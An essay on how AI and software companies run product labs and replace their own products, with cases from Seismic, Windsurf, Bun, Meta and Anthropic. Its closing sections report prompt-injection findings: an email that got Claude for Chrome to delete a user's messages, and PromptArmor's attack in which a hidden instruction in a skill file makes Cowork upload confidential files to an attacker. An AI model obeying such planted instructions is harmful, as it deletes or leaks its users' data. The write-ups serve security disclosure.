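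The team built an agent that makes presentations from approved material, and a tool that lets salespeople practise conversations with customers. The practice tool is probably the Role-Play Agent that Seismic (2025) announced that June. The team also threw away a lot of work, sometimes starting again because another company had released a better model.

One Seismic product, an agent that answered questions about a customer's analytics, reached a pilot that lasted several months. Testers loved it, but only about 90% of its answers were accurate, so a manager who asked ten questions would get one wrong answer on average, with no easy way to tell which. Seismic withdrew the agent. TechIntelPro's *Seismic Fall 2025 Release Introduces New AI Agents* lists an Analytics Agent, but it is unclear whether this is the withdrawn product or a later version. The listed agent links its answers to the relevant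 reports, so users would at least have a way to check them.

When another team prepares one of the incubation team's products for general release, a member of the incubation team stays closely involved with the first version, hears the feedback and helps adjust the product. The incubation team remains accountable for the product's success. Mantripragada said its members are "not isolated" but "connected in strategic ways". O'Reilly and Tushman recommend a similar arrangement in which senior managers connect the teams, but here an engineer connects them too.

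Seismic says that since it formed the incubation team, products built with AI have reached the market two to three times as fast as products built without AI. This does not show how much the team contributed, because the AI products may have been smaller and the relaxed rules might have helped any group of engineers. It would be fairer to compare the team's AI products with AI products that Seismic's other teams built under the normal rules.

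### The case against separate teams

One objection is that people who have to follow the rules resent colleagues who do not. Of the three companies, Seismic is the most exposed to this problem, because it picked six of its best engineers and exempted them. Mantripragada tries to address it by making the team useful to everyone else. Its members show their products, including failed ones, to other engineers, and other teams have adopted some of their techniques. This probably helps, but the other engineers still have to follow the rules, and Fortune did not quote any of them.

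Hex dealt with the problem by no longer reserving AI work for a few engineers. It doesn't mention resentment in its account, but it says that AI is fun to work on and that most engineers had been shut out of it. At PostHog, being on a separate team is less of a privilege, because the company divides all its staff into small teams and makes them as self-sufficient as it can. Working fast with AI is also normal there, and by September 2026 agents were opening 70% of the proposed changes to its main codebase. Lant expects colleagues to complain that they don't "get" the new product, but that is easier to live with than envy.

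Joshua Gans's objection is that a separate team may also build something the main organisation will not adopt. Hex had a version of this problem when its AI features had to catch up with the rest of the product. PostHog's transfer of self-driving to the web app is the best evidence here that a company can overcome it. The transfer was easier because the desktop and web products already used the same data, and a tool that one team writes for agents becomes available in both. PostHog now also keeps Desktop's source code in the same repository as its other products.

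Seismic relies on a person to pass on the knowledge, which is simple but hard to do many times. If three products needed someone at once, half the incubation team would be busy with finished work. Hex's method may be better when the company already knows which product the work is for. Hex's platform engineers join the product team at the beginning, so the people who will own the result help build it and there is less to hand over.

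The remaining objection is that nobody commits to a product that may soon disappear. The entrepreneur Sahil Lavingia made this case in *The trouble with ‘lab’ companies* (2011), about start-ups that called themselves "labs" and produced one app after another. He argued that their employees would work fewer late nights and be less careful about details, and that some would leave when the company abandoned the subject they cared about. Users would hold back too. Lavingia refused to use an app called Oink because he doubted it would last, and its makers closed it a few months later.

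Customers of an established company take a smaller risk. If PostHog closed Desktop, they would still have their data and the web app. Because the code is open source, they could in principle maintain the program themselves. But three names and a waiting list that came back will not reassure anyone choosing a tool for a whole engineering department.

PostHog's fixed runway gives employees some protection, since they know nobody will close the project after one bad month. Anthropic Labs reviews its projects every two weeks, which offers less protection, but it moves people to another project when theirs ends. Seismic makes its team answer for products after release, so the engineers cannot neglect the details and move on to the next idea. Hex avoids most of the problem because its product teams are permanent, and an engineer whose feature fails still serves the same customers.

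Too much commitment can also be harmful. Seismic had worked on its analytics agent for months, and users were enthusiastic, but the company decided that 90% was not good enough. That decision was easier because the incubation team had other projects. A start-up with no other product might have released the agent anyway.

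## Does faster AI progress make replacement easier?

OpenAI replaced its desktop app five months after it released the Codex app, and Anthropic merged Cowork with its chatbot after eight months. Disk drive makers took more than a decade to change from one size of disk to the next. One explanation is that AI progress makes self-disruption easier. New models make old designs obsolete, coding agents make software easier to rebuild, and a few people can now finish a product that used to need a department.

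There is good evidence for all three, but not all of them favour replacement. If AI progress makes the parent product obsolete sooner, it may also make the replacement obsolete sooner, leaving less time to earn back the replacement's cost.

### Windsurf's three products

In a 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Building a magical AI code editor used by over 1 million developers*, Varun Mohan said that Windsurf, the coding software company he ran, should cannibalise its product every 6 to 12 months. He said each new version should make the one before it "look silly".

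His company had already changed its product twice. According to the research firm Sacra, Mohan and Douglas Chen founded it in 2021 as Exafunction, which helped other companies run AI models efficiently on graphics chips (GPUs). By the middle of 2022, it had eight employees, managed more than 10,000 GPUs, had a couple of million dollars in revenue and took in more cash than it spent, according to *Varun Mohan*, the Lenny's Podcast transcript of the interview.

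Exafunction was useful because AI models were varied. Mohan had worked on self-driving cars, which used many different model designs, and he expected companies to pay someone else to deal with the complexity. Then general-purpose models improved. A company that wanted to sort customer reviews into positive and negative would no longer train a small model for the job, because it could use a large one. By mid-2023, nearly all the important models used the same basic design, the transformer. Exafunction was profitable when it changed course, but its customers were losing their reason to use it.

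After raising $28 million, Mohan and Chen dropped the GPU business overnight. AIM Research's *For Varun Mohan, Insights Are Always Depreciating* reports that the team started on a coding tool over a weekend and released it within two months. Codeium, as it was called, completed lines of code as a programmer typed. Mohan admitted that it was much worse than GitHub Copilot at first, and that its only advantage was being free.

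Dropping the GPU business was a pivot, since all eight people moved to the new product. The second change was closer to self-disruption because the old product stayed available. Codeium ran inside other companies' code editors, mostly VS Code. Mohan expected AI to write more than 90% of software and programmers mainly to review it. VS Code gave Codeium little control over what programmers saw. To suggest a change to existing code, Codeium had to generate a picture of the new code and place it beside the cursor.

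The company therefore built its own editor, Windsurf, from a copy of VS Code's open-source code. Mohan said programmers accepted suggestions three times as often in the new editor, with the same models. If so, the models could already do more than the old design allowed. But people who switch editors may also be keener on AI than people who don't, which could explain part of the increase.

A million developers tried Windsurf in its first four months. Mohan expected its lead to lose value quickly unless the company kept disrupting itself, but the company broke up before he could test that. In July 2025, after OpenAI's planned purchase fell through, Google hired Mohan, Chen and some of their researchers and paid a reported $2.4 billion to license the technology. On July 14 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including its product, brand and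 customers. In 2026 Cognition turned Windsurf into Devin Desktop. Jeff Wang, who ran Windsurf after Mohan left, wrote in a farewell message on Product Hunt that the Windsurf name had lasted less than a year and a half.

Giving up the GPU business still looks like a good decision, since Google and Cognition wanted the coding products. But Windsurf lasted no longer under its own name than the products it had replaced. A company that follows Mohan's rule has to earn back the cost of each product within about a year, so it needs to build cheaply.

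### Rebuilding in hours, days or weeks

In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting software from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, and software companies have quoted him ever since. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several companies that have recently gone against his advice, including Shopify, X and Discord.

Mike Krieger of Anthropic Labs told Every that he recently had Claude rebuild Burbn, an app he and Kevin Systrom spent almost a year on before Instagram. The rebuild took about two hours. The copy had all the original features and added photo filters. Krieger suspected that the model had information about what the founders went on to build.

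But Burbn had failed, so the two hours produced a copy of an app people had not wanted. The founders had spent much of that year finding out what was wrong with it, and then took about three months to build Instagram. Krieger thinks AI would have helped them reach some dead ends sooner, but they would still have needed to watch people use the app to learn what to cut.

The rewrite of Bun is a harder test, because millions of people depend on the result. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and Claude Code is one of the products built on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days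 in May 2026.

Sumner spent about three hours agreeing with Claude on how to translate each common Zig pattern into Rust. He tested the rules on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, and at least two others checked it for bugs. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

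The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but nothing worked at that point. Claude spent most of the remaining time fixing errors until the new version passed all of Bun's tests. The tests included more than a million checks and were written in a third language, so they could run on the Rust version unchanged. They already defined what Bun should do, so neither Sumner nor Claude had to decide that.

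The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, with no time for other improvements, and said Bun would never have done that. If each engineer cost $300,000 a year, the year's work would have cost $900,000, more than five times as much.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a Claude model that the company had not yet released. He reported 19 new faults, all since fixed. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was more sceptical. On July 27, more than ten weeks after Sumner had adopted the Rust version, it still had no official release. Bun's automated account had 2,475 proposed code changes that nobody had dealt with, almost double the number 18 days earlier. The port did work in practice, as Claude Code had been running on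 it since June, according to Willison (2026). But Bun's team had spent far longer preparing a release than Claude had spent writing the code.

GitHub took a slower approach with the software that handles its Copilot agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Sumner had replaced everything at once because he thought a gradual change would leave too much temporary code behind. Stephen Toub instead replaced the old code piece by piece in 128 steps, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026).

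GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, though nobody read all 800,000 lines.

| Project | Time with AI | Cost of the AI | Time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Burbn | About 2 hours | Not published | Almost a year, including wrong turns |
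| Bun, from Zig to Rust | 11 days | About $165,000 | Three engineers for a year (Sumner's estimate) |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | A whole team for a year or two (Toub's estimate) |

These projects show that a company can now replace the code it has. That weakens part of Joshua Gans's argument about BlackBerry, which could not easily redesign the way it made its phones. A software company in the same position might rebuild its product in a few months.

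But all three projects copied existing products. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* argues that the code is the most faithful description of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. Agents that port a program can follow that description. A product meant to replace the old one has to behave differently, and nobody has written a million checks for the new behavior. A company should therefore probably expect to save less on a new product than on a port. Rivals can also copy an existing product just as cheaply.

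### What a small team can finish

Some small teams have also built new products quickly. In January 2026, a handful of Microsoft engineers started Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that shares the name "Cowork" with Anthropic's. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that it was on sale worldwide about four and a half months later. The team then moved it to another programming language while customers were using it.

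On one day in October, nine engineers added 1,211 changes to the product's code. That is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day, so they cannot have read every change carefully. Automated checks and other agents examined all of the changes, and the engineers concentrated on the risky ones. The number of changes is a poor measure of progress, because an agent can split the same work into ten changes or a hundred.

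Kilo, a start-up that makes a coding agent, gives individual engineers even more freedom. *How cutting out product management enabled Kilo to compete* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how one of its 14 engineers designed, built and launched a subscription plan in three days. He did not write a formal plan or ask for approval, and he released a new version on each of the next five days. Scott Breitenother, Kilo's chief executive, said the worst problems with this approach had been minor, such as wording that differed between two pages. All of Kilo's staff are senior, and the company is too young to have many old customers or contracts to protect.

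A product that one engineer can build in a week can be working before anyone has to approve a budget. That also lets it get past the middle managers who block such projects in Christensen's account. Those managers may still block it later, when it needs salespeople, computing power or a place in the main app.

It is harder to say how much AI speeds up a typical team. In the 2025 interview, Mohan estimated that AI had made his own engineers 30% to 40% more productive. To explain why the figure was not higher, he gave the example of a project that takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI cuts those 30 hours to three, the project still takes 73, so the team can do about 37% more work in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 43%.

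Mohan had no comparison group, and a trial from the same period suggests that such estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but the tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

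The first trial is now useful mainly as history, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second one in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR decided to change the design of the experiment.

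The projects of 2026 exceeded Mohan's limit of 43% because agents had also taken over much of the other 70 hours. On Bun, agents reviewed the code, ran the tests and fixed the faults. People still have to do some of that work in older and more delicate software. Microsoft tried GitHub's coding agent on the core of .NET, a programming platform with millions of lines of code. Over ten months, the agent proposed 878 changes and the team accepted 535, according to a summary on daily.dev. The agent did best at removing old code and worst at making code run faster. The team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it.

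### What a short-lived product is worth

Suppose a product earns p a year until it becomes obsolete. Let r be the interest rate and h the yearly rate of obsolescence, so the product lasts 1/h years on average. The product is then worth p/(r + h). This is the formula for an income that never ends, p/r, with h added to r because obsolescence and interest both reduce the value of future profit.

In a simple example, a company's old product earns $100 million a year, and its new one would earn $130 million and replace the old one completely. The interest rate is 10%. If products last ten years on average, h is 0.1, and the old product is worth $100 million/(0.1 + 0.1), or $500 million. If they last one year, h is 1. Mohan's plan to replace his product every 6 to 12 months corresponds to an h between 1 and 2.

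| How fast the products age | Old product ($ million) | New product ($ million) | Gain before building costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slowly (h = 0.1) | 500 | 650 | 150 |
| Both fast (h = 1) | 91 | 118 | 27 |
| Old one fast (h = 1), new one half as fast (h = 0.5) | 91 | 217 | 126 |

In both of the first two rows, the new product earns the company an extra $30 million a year. That is the company's whole gain, because the new product's earnings replace the old one's (Arrow's replacement effect). When both products age fast, the company collects the extra money for a much shorter time, so faster progress makes replacement less attractive if nothing else changes.

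The cost of building can reverse this. The company should build the new product in all three cases if it costs $10 million, and in none of them if it costs $200 million. At $100 million, the company should build it when both products age slowly but not when both age fast.

The gain falls by a factor of 5.5 from the first row to the second, so the cost of building has to fall by at least as much for the company to stay as willing to replace its product. On the salaries assumed above, agents cut the cost of porting Bun by almost exactly that factor. A saving that large would only just offset the change in how long products last, and agents would probably save less on a new product than on a port.

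In the third row, fast progress does favour replacement, because the old product is about to lose its value and the new one will last longer. Mohan's GPU business was in this position, because it depended on there being a variety of models, and that variety was disappearing. A product built around a weakness that the next model will fix has a high h, while a product that improves with each new model, as OpenAI's Codex did, should have a lower h.

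Replacement can also be a bad choice when the new product would become obsolete faster than the old one. If the old product has an h of 0.1 and the new one 0.5, the company loses $283 million by switching, even before it pays for the work. In 2021, Google could reasonably have seen Search as durable and any chatbot it released as a product that the next model would soon make obsolete.

The model compares replacing the old product now with never replacing it. It leaves out an important option, which is to wait for the old product to fail and launch the new one then. If customers were still there, the company would collect the profits from both products in turn. In the third case, that would be worth about $288 million before building costs, compared with $217 million for replacing the old product immediately. The company might still move early because a rival may have taken the customers by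 then, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model. Such a rival is more likely when products are cheap to build.

Building a product faster also makes it more likely to be current at launch. Suppose an idea starts to age when work on it begins. The chance that it is still current at launch is e^(−hT), where h is the yearly rate at which ideas become outdated and T is the number of years the work takes. If h is 1, a product that takes a year to build has a 37% chance of still being current at launch. The chance is 69% for one that takes four and a half months, like Copilot Cowork, and 97% for one that takes 11 days. When products age this fast, finishing sooner can be worth more to a company than saving money on the work.

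### What does not get faster

In the Every interview, Krieger said his group had several times built a whole product, decided it was too complicated or rested on a wrong assumption, and built it again in days. He thought companies should be far more willing to do this, but he also described several ways that building fast had caused trouble.

One recent project at Labs had far too many features before anyone outside had tried it. Adding each option had seemed to take almost no effort, since an engineer could ask Claude Code for it and come back to find it finished. Together, the options were hard to test and explain to new users. Ten on/off options make 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles that. Krieger finds that models are good at adding features but not at choosing which to remove.

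People also learn less about a product when they build it so quickly. While making Instagram, Krieger had to decide how every part should work. When he now asks engineers why they did something a certain way, they often say the choice came from the model.

Dan Shipper, who interviewed him, had the same problem with Proof, a document editor he had built with AI. He kept adding features until the early versions were unpleasant to use, then threw them away and built a much simpler one. The new version became popular and began to crash. Colleagues offered to help him fix it, but he had to ask the model how the code worked before he could explain it to them.

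Customers are a harder limit, because they do not adapt faster when engineers do. About six months after Krieger became Anthropic's chief product officer, the company released a large redesign of the Claude app. Most of the response was good, but one customer sent an angry email. He had just recorded 20 hours of training videos for his company, and the redesign had made them all outdated.

Anthropic's budget does not include the time customers spend redoing training, which grows with the number of customers. If 1,000 companies each had to redo 20 hours of training, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. By comparison, Sumner thought porting all of Bun by hand would have taken three engineers one year. Customers would also have to redo their training ten times as often if a company replaced its product every year instead of every ten years.

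Old features are hard to remove for similar reasons. Styles, a feature of the Claude app that controls how Claude writes, has few users, and people can get similar results in other ways. Anthropic has discussed removing it more than once. The last time, it found that a few companies relied on it heavily. At one, the chief executive had written a house style and given it to every employee.

Even a rewrite that nobody is supposed to notice has to accommodate such habits. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, recalls moving a small blogging program to a newer platform some years before coding agents existed. Old web addresses and passwords still had to work. An agent could have done much of the work, but somebody would still have had to know that keeping them working mattered.

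Krieger suggested ways to make replacement easier for customers. Companies could switch Cowork off for their employees from the first day. An AI developer could also run the old and new versions side by side for a while, with Claude helping to maintain both. In the long run, he would like features such as Styles to become optional add-ons, so customers who depend on one can keep it after Anthropic removes it from the main product.

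## Who decides: staff, computing power, release and safety review

A company that runs an old product alongside its replacement needs engineers and chips for both, and someone has to decide how much each gets. In 2025, newspapers reported sharp disagreements over such decisions among leaders at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Meta's protected group

In May 2025, Meta's product leaders still ran most of its AI work. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that the chief product officer, Chris Cox, split this work between a team for AI features in the company's apps and a team for the underlying models, including Llama. The research unit FAIR stayed separate.

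About a month later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put an outsider in charge: Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, recounts the story the two men later told on a podcast. Llama 4 had disappointed in April, and Zuckerberg had asked Wang for advice. After a 44-minute call, Wang sent him a memo recommending a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch. Meta bought 49% of Scale for more than $14 billion and made Wang its chief AI officer. According to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), his new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, took over the existing model, product and FAIR teams and added a lab for the next generation of models.

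Wang himself led the new lab, which was called TBD Lab, for "to be determined". Reuters' *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025) reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described it in September as a few dozen people meant to reach the frontier of AI within one to two years. Capital Brief, citing The New York Times, reports that Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who had run the start-up Safe Superintelligence, took charge of new AI features. TBD Lab trained models and left products to others, so it was not yet a product lab, but Meta protected it like one.

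TBD Lab's staff sat next to Zuckerberg's office, behind glass panels. Two unnamed people told The New York Times that he wanted to keep the team away from the company's bureaucracy (Tan, 2025, *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*). In October Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in the superintelligence organisation. *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (Axios, 2025) reports that the cuts fell on FAIR, AI products and AI infrastructure, while TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring. In a memo to staff, Wang wrote that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta expected most of those affected to find other jobs in the company.

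### Feeds first, or the frontier first?

The New York Times reported the best-known dispute in December 2025, citing unnamed sources (Keegan and Molla, *Meta training its new AI using rival models*). According to its report, Cox and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's team to train its new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before turning to products. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025) adds that researchers in TBD Lab thought many executives cared only about social media.

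Both positions made sense. If a better model raised Meta's $200 billion in annual advertising revenue by 1%, the company would gain $2 billion a year, and it could measure the effect within weeks. But a model built to rank posts and choose ads might not be good at anything else, and Meta's rivals would be improving their own models in the meantime. The two sides disagreed mainly about what to do first, since Wang did not rule out making products later.

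The newspaper also reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to move $2 billion from the next year's budget for Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, to the AI group. Meta disputed this, according to Slashdot, and said the budget was not final, according to Keegan and Molla. Even if the report is right, the money would have come from another expensive experiment, not from Facebook or Instagram.

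Meta expects its overall capital investments to reach $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Wang said on the podcast that Li took him aside several times at the end of 2025 to warn that the results would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if the model failed. Witman's article quotes Zuckerberg as asking Wang about much the same thing.

Not all of that money is for Wang's group. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, projected that Meta would have more computing power for AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year, but that a meaningful portion would go to recommendations and advertising (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*). Counting only the sites it could confidently assign to the superintelligence group, the firm estimated the group's computing power for training at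 about the level of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In January, Meta had also given Gross a new group to plan the company's computing needs years ahead, according to Fortune (2026).

Kan and colleagues report that in May 2026 Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of its recent graduates, to write training tasks for its models full time. Each task consists of a job for a model, such as fixing a bug, and a way to check the result. Wang had originally advised that Meta did not need many people. That may be true of the researchers who design a model, but those researchers now depended on thousands of colleagues from the rest of the company.

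### Muse gives the group its own product

The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kan and colleagues found that it trailed two free Chinese models on most benchmarks. *Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*, a Financial Times article from June, quotes a former employee who thought Meta's leaders had set a low bar for it. The article also says Meta expected Muse Spark and later models to improve its content and advertising, so Cox and Bosworth seem to have eventually got part of what they reportedly wanted.

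By then the group was working on a product too. Friedman had been using OpenClaw, the open-source agent, and told Wang he thought it had promise. In an interview translated in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang said the group built a prototype in a week or two in February 2026. The group then spent seven months making the agent reliable, testing and training it on a list of more than 100 abilities. Fewer than 200 people worked on the agent. More than 200 researchers reported directly to Wang, so there were few of the middle managers who, in Christensen's account, filter out strange ideas.

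Meta released the agent, also called Muse, in the United States on September 8. People can connect it to their email, bank and other accounts and ask it to fill in forms, book tables or pay bills. *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that it is free as an app and as an "in-stream" chatbot that helps with purchases. In a speech two weeks later, Zuckerberg called Muse the "centerpiece" of Meta's plans. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) summarises Casey Newton's Platformer column on the speech. In *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?*, Newton (2026) thought Meta might be getting ahead of itself.

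Muse changed the group's position within Meta. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram supplied the money, and Wang could offer them a better model at some later date. A year later, his group had a consumer product that Zuckerberg expected to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). If Zuckerberg is right, the group no longer has to justify itself by how much it helps the feeds.

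Muse could also take business from those feeds. Someone who asks an agent to find and buy a pair of shoes may see fewer shoe advertisements on Instagram. But Muse is still too small for this to matter. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada opened accounts in the first six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), but many did not become regular users. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data, reports that just over 3 million people gave it an instruction in a week. Meta (2026) told investors in July that 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps every day, more than 1,000 times Muse's weekly total. Nobody has shown that Muse users spend less time on Facebook or Instagram.

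Zuckerberg could settle these conflicts himself because he controls most of the votes at Meta. He may have to keep doing so, since in September Meta started another unit, under the executive CJ Desai, to sell AI to businesses (Meta, 2026), and it will presumably need chips too. Companies whose chief executive has less power or time need rules for the decisions that a product lab and a product organisation are most likely to clash over. The cases suggest some rules, though none has been properly tested.

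### Who gets the computing power?

A product lab wants a guaranteed supply of chips, because it cannot predict which experiment will need them or when. The product organisation wants enough to serve its customers at the busiest hour, and it can show how much money each chip earns. If the company gives chips to whoever earns the most from them today, the lab will nearly always lose.

That comparison is often wrong because it uses averages. Suppose the product organisation runs 1,000 chips that earn $10 million a month, or $10,000 each. It uses the first chips for its most valuable work and the last 50 for things customers barely notice, such as slightly longer answers. Without those 50, monthly revenue would fall by only $100,000, so moving them to the lab costs the company $2,000 a chip, not $10,000.

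The simplest rule is for an executive above both the lab and the main product team to reserve a share of computing power for the lab in advance, say 3% for six months. The lab can lend out unused capacity as long as it can get it back. Kan and colleagues apply a similar test to Meta as a whole. They don't mind Meta renting out spare capacity for a while, but would see a long contract with no right to reclaim the chips as a sign that it had lost its resolve.

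A reservation of this kind provides enough computing power for experiments, but a product that becomes popular can use up the lab's share in days. The company then has to choose between turning users away and taking chips from an established product. OpenAI faced that choice with Sora and shut the product down. Setting a limit on the number of users before launch at least lets managers make the choice calmly.

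### Who may take staff?

The best people for a new product are often the ones the old product can least spare, because they know the customers and the code. The product organisation will have to answer for any delay after they leave. From the lab's point of view, a manager who can refuse every transfer can veto the whole experiment.

Meta at first avoided taking staff from its product teams by hiring outsiders, some for hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Kan and colleagues. But this created a group with different pay, different rules and little attachment to the company's main business. The anonymous accounts of an "us-versus-them" mood are consistent with those differences. Later, Meta moved 3,000 engineers at once, taking them directly from other teams.

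A company can let the old team's manager delay a transfer but not block it. Eight weeks would be enough to hand over most work. The manager should also receive the money to hire a replacement, and the person who moves should have a right to come back, so that their career does not depend on a risky project succeeding. Anthropic Labs limits the damage from transfers differently, by staying below 20 people and moving successful teams out of the lab.

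Such limits work less well as a product grows. A prototype of Muse took a week or two to build, but making it dependable took as many as 200 people. When a product lab needs that many people, it is in effect asking for a department, and the company should decide openly whether to create one.

### Who approves a launch?

Product labs want to release early, while the product is still easy to change. The product organisation has to protect the company's reputation, its contracts and its relations with partners. It may also want to protect its own sales, but will rarely say so. Outsiders could not tell how much of Google's delay in releasing LaMDA came from caution and how much from the wish to protect Search.

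Splitting the approval in two would make the motives easier to see. The lab could have a standing right to release a research preview to a limited number of people. The product organisation could object within, say, ten working days, but only in writing and on agreed grounds, which could include a breach of contract or confusion between two products but not lost sales. An executive above both would rule on any objection.

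Safety and security reviewers would decide separately and report to neither the lab nor the main product's team. They would need the power to stop a launch, because otherwise the lab could treat their findings as one more objection from people who dislike the product. The senior managers at Google who approved Bard despite some reviewers' objections may have been right, but they were under pressure to compete with ChatGPT.

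### Who supports or withdraws the old product?

Once the new product works, the team that built it usually wants to shut down the old one, so that engineers don't have to maintain two systems and users don't hesitate between them. But the product organisation wants to keep the old one for customers who depend on it.

Whoever decides when to close the old product should also bear the consequences. The lab will close it too soon if another team has to answer the complaints, and the product organisation will keep it too long if someone else's budget covers it. OpenAI solved this by putting one person in charge of both Codex and ChatGPT. Where two people remain in charge, the new product's budget could cover the old one's upkeep from the day the company announces the replacement, which would give the lab a reason to make switching easy.

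Customers also need a closing date they can rely on. Sourcegraph gave Cody's individual users four weeks' notice, and they had little power to object. A minimum notice period, set before anyone knows which product will close, would protect such users better than negotiation.

Meta faced this decision over Llama. It had given those models away, and many developers built products on them. Keegan and Molla describe Meta's move towards closed models that it can charge for, and Muse Spark was closed. Meta could not take Llama back from people who had already downloaded it, but it had not promised them a free successor.

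### What triggers a safety review?

The large AI developers have published frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe to release. They mainly cover extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and a loss of human control. Those dangers depend largely on what the model can do, so reviews under the frameworks mostly start when there is a new model.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model changes the analysis. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities.

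OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the broadest of the three. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems (even if only OpenAI's staff use them), and important new features that mean earlier findings no longer apply.

| Framework | New frontier model | New product on a model already released |
|---|---|---|
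| Anthropic | Yes, if significantly more capable | Not by itself |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, if the product changes the risks enough |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Not unless the model gains meaningful new capabilities |

Companies can therefore often release an experimental product without a fresh review under these frameworks. At OpenAI, someone first has to judge whether the product has changed the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

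Some testing still takes place. In August 2025 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could use the Chrome browser, and published test results in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. The company had tested it against prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material the AI reads. In one of the 123 test cases, an email told Claude to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and Claude did so without asking. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added protections and 11.2% afterwards. Anthropic then offered the product to only 1,000 subscribers. No common standard required it to run these tests or publish the results.

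A new product can make an old model much more dangerous to the person using it. The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that strangers may have written, and a way to send information out. A malicious document may make a chatbot give a silly answer, but it can make an agent with all three send someone's files to a thief, even when both use the same model.

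### The first days of Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026, at first only for Mac users with its expensive Max subscription. It ran on models that people could already use elsewhere. In the announcement, Anthropic warned that Cowork could delete files if told to and might misunderstand an instruction, and that prompt injections were possible. It advised people to give clear instructions and watch for suspicious behaviour. Willison thought it unfair to expect people who are not programmers to recognise an attack.

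When Anthropic extended the Cowork preview to its business plans later that month, it gave employers a setting to turn Cowork off. During the preview, the setting applied to the whole organisation, so a company could not allow Cowork for its engineers and block it for its lawyers. Anthropic also told these customers not to use Cowork for regulated work because their audit logs did not include its activity, but this warning protected only companies whose administrators had read it.

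Two days after the first release, the security company PromptArmor described an attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). In its demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential documents and adds a file from the internet that supposedly teaches Claude a useful skill. Hidden instructions in the file tell Claude to send the user's largest document to Anthropic's file storage service using the attacker's access key. Cowork's protections block most outside connections but allow connections to Anthropic's service, so the document reaches the attacker's account without Cowork ever asking the user for permission.

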